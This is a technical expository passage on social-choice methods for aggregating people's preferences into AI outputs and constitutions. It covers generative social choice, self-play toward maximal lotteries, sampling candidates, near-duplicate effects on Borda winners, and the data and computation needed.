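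For 100 people and five statements, the ideal process needs only five generative queries and 300 predicted ratings. But each generative query requires searching over every possible statement, which can be computationally hard. Suppose each person approves any constitution that meets at least one of their two demands, such as including principle 3 or leaving out principle 8. Finding the constitution with the most approvals is then the maximum 2-satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. A language model may often find a good answer, but the theorem assumes that it finds the best one.

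In 2024, Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o and a voting procedure to condense 100 Americans' views on abortion into five statements. They then asked another 100 people to rate the statements and assigned 20 people to each. Of these people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The number was 78 for five statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the original answers. Most of the quality therefore came from the language model, and the voting procedure improved it modestly.

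The individual queries were imperfect. The predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o was also poor at identifying like-minded groups, so Fish and colleagues used a clustering algorithm for that step.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the theory to such errors and replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length. They allow predicted ratings to be off by up to β levels. A generated statement may win only a share γ of the support that the best one could, with its support counted at a rating δ levels lower, and the model may search only statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. The guarantee then weakens by 2β + δ levels, and a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large to be covered.

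With β = δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, for example, the loss is three levels and groups must be about 1.4 times as large. This is a weak guarantee on a six-level scale. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss in rating levels, and that the group-size requirement is close to the best possible.

They tested the process on three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving a city, with 41 to 80 people in each. On a scale from 1 to 6, the process received average ratings between 3.39 and 3.87, while the best of four simpler methods received between 3.06 and 3.28. Of the alternative statements they checked, 5 to 19 per cent revealed a neglected group, compared with 13 to 30 per cent for the best simpler method on each data set. However, all the ratings came from a separate GPT-4o prompt and correlated only weakly with those the process itself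 used. The results are therefore limited evidence of how well real participants would feel represented.

### Self-play towards a maximal lottery

A maximal lottery avoids choosing a single winner, but the linear program that computes it needs a variable for every response. Nash learning approximates the lottery through self-play. The model generates answers, a preference model compares them with answers from earlier versions of the model, and training makes the winning answers more likely.

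The choice of opponents matters when majorities form a cycle. In the earlier example with 23 voters, *z* beats *x*, *y* beats *z* and *x* beats *y*. A model that always learned to beat its latest version would keep moving from *x* to *z* to *y* and back to *x*. If each version instead makes the best reply to the mix of all earlier versions, a classical result in game theory implies that the mix approaches the maximal lottery. But training a neural network only approximates best replies.

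Halpern and colleagues explain that a penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the equilibrium unique. With this penalty, the guarantee on average welfare holds only relative to models that stay equally close to the starting model, so it means little if the starting model is poor. Self-play also needs predicted preferences between answers that no person has compared, and errors in those predictions affect the result even if training converges well.

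### Sampled candidates

A voting rule can only choose among the candidates it receives. The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, is an AI system for finding common ground in a group. It samples 16 statements from a language model and keeps the winner of a simulated vote. It does this four times, and the group then votes on the four winners.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) ask how many samples are enough. They use a version of the proportional veto core in which a group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the model's possible output to that statement. With a tolerance ε of 0.1, a group of 30 per cent of people can block a statement only if that share is more than 80 per cent. At least a share ε of the output, here 10 per cent, is always safe from blocking, so the probability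 of drawing at least one safe statement is at least 81 per cent with 16 samples and 95 per cent with 30.

Recognising the safe statement takes far more samples. Chooi and colleagues draw many statements, then repeatedly pick a random person and delete that person's least favourite of those remaining, until one is left. For ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their proof requires about 10,800 statements and nearly as many deletions. This number doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it grows roughly with 1/ε². No algorithm can avoid that growth, because telling two nearly balanced populations apart takes about that many observations.

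### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, which can change the Borda winner. In the 23-voter example, *z* beats *y* by 25 points to 24. Suppose the sample also contains a paraphrase of *z*, and voters are evenly split between the two versions. Then *y* gains 13 points from the voters who prefer it to the paraphrase, while *z* gains only 11.5. *y* now wins by 37 points to 36.5, although nobody's opinion has changed. Reward models have the same problem to the extent that they follow the Borda count.

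Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it. If *z* and its paraphrase each count half, *z* wins again. The remedy assumes that people are almost evenly split between near-duplicates. If all 23 voters preferred *x* to a copy of *x* with a typing error, adding the copy would lift *x* from last place to first in the Borda count, and *x* would still be first if both counted half. The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but even very close paraphrases can.

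Ignoring duplicates is not obviously right. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, a rule that ignores exact copies can elect it. Under the proportional veto core, the minority can block it because there are 99 neutral statements. A developer therefore has to decide whether the number of similar answers is an accident of sampling or a reasonable measure of what counts as mainstream.

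### Few voters and few comparisons

Developers also generalise from a sample of people, each of whom answers a few questions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models the data as random pairs of a person and an issue. For yes-or-no issues, the sample needed to estimate every possible outcome's popularity grows roughly with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of issues for which the possible outcomes include every combination of answers. The VC dimension of 30 independent principles is 30, so the sample grows with the number of principles rather than with the number of possible constitutions, which is about a billion. Qiu also proves versions of Arrow's theorem for sampled votes, so a larger sample doesn't remove the conflict between desirable properties.

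A developer who keeps only the totals from pairwise comparisons loses some information, even with an unlimited number of comparisons. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, describes two populations that rank six language models. In one, 60 per cent rank them *abcdef* and 40 per cent rank them in reverse. The other has ten different rankings but the same pairwise totals. The top three, *a*, *b* and *c*, include the favourite of every person in the second population, but they are the three models that 40 per cent of the first population like least.

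To find a set of *k* models that represents such groups, Haghtalab and colleagues ask each person for a number of comparisons that grows roughly with *k*. Their algorithm guarantees that, for any model left out of the set, at most about 16/*k* of people would prefer it to every model in the set. The guarantee is empty for sets of 16 or fewer models, though the method did much better than the bound in their experiments.

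### Whether low-dimensional structure helps

Structure can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query can consider only an eighth of the participants, an algorithm may need exponentially many queries. For five statements, the bound is about seven million queries with 1,000 people and about 10^72 with 10,000. The proof uses an artificial population in which every small group has a favourite statement that nobody else likes.

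If people and statements are points in three-dimensional space and people prefer closer statements, this can't happen. Queries about a random sample are enough, and the sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population. The developer needs to know only a limit on how complex the preferences are, not the dimensions themselves. But the required sample grows with the fourth power of the number of statements, so the result matters more for a national consultation than for a survey of a few hundred people.

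*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that answers contentious questions by consulting simulated individuals. It represents people and responses as directions in a shared space and assumes that people prefer responses whose direction is closer to their own. To choose ten representative responses with 95 per cent confidence and a tolerance of four percentage points in group size, its formula requires a sample of about 6,900 people for a population of 10 million and 9,000 for 8 billion. When the space has few dimensions, the sample size can depend on the number of dimensions rather than on the population. But the guarantee is loose. If a large group rates a response at 0.94 out of 1, the formula guarantees only that some member of the group rates a chosen response at 0.17 or more.

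These results make preferences easier to learn, but they don't necessarily make a winner easier to compute. For example, if each pair of alternatives is treated as a yes-or-no issue, the VC dimension of all rankings of *m* alternatives is only *m* − 1. This is because a ranking can settle the pairs in a set independently only if they form no loop, and a set without loops has at most *m* − 1 pairs. The number of comparisons needed to estimate how well every ranking fits the population therefore grows only slightly faster than *m*. But finding the ranking that best fits those comparisons is Kemeny's problem, which is NP-hard even when people and alternatives are points in a plane. Low-dimensional models of annotators can therefore reduce the number of questions a developer has to ask without making the computation easy.

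If every point on a line is a possible policy and preferences are single-peaked, a program can find the median peak by sorting people's favourite points, without listing any alternatives. A random sample of people gives a good estimate of that median. The developer still has to produce a policy that matches the chosen point.

A similar structure makes linked principles easy to aggregate. Suppose people can be lined up so that each principle's supporters are all at one end. If the number of people is odd, the majority result is the middle person's constitution, so it is consistent if that person's answers are. Likewise, the majority ranking in a single-crossing profile is the middle voter's ranking. A program can test whether such a line-up of people exists by trying each person as the leftmost, grouping the people who agree with that person on each principle, and checking whether these groups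 are nested.

With 30 principles, at most 31 different ballots can fit such an order, and a survey of 1,000 people would probably contain more. But as with rankings, the developer can skip the search for an order and check whether the winning answers are compatible.
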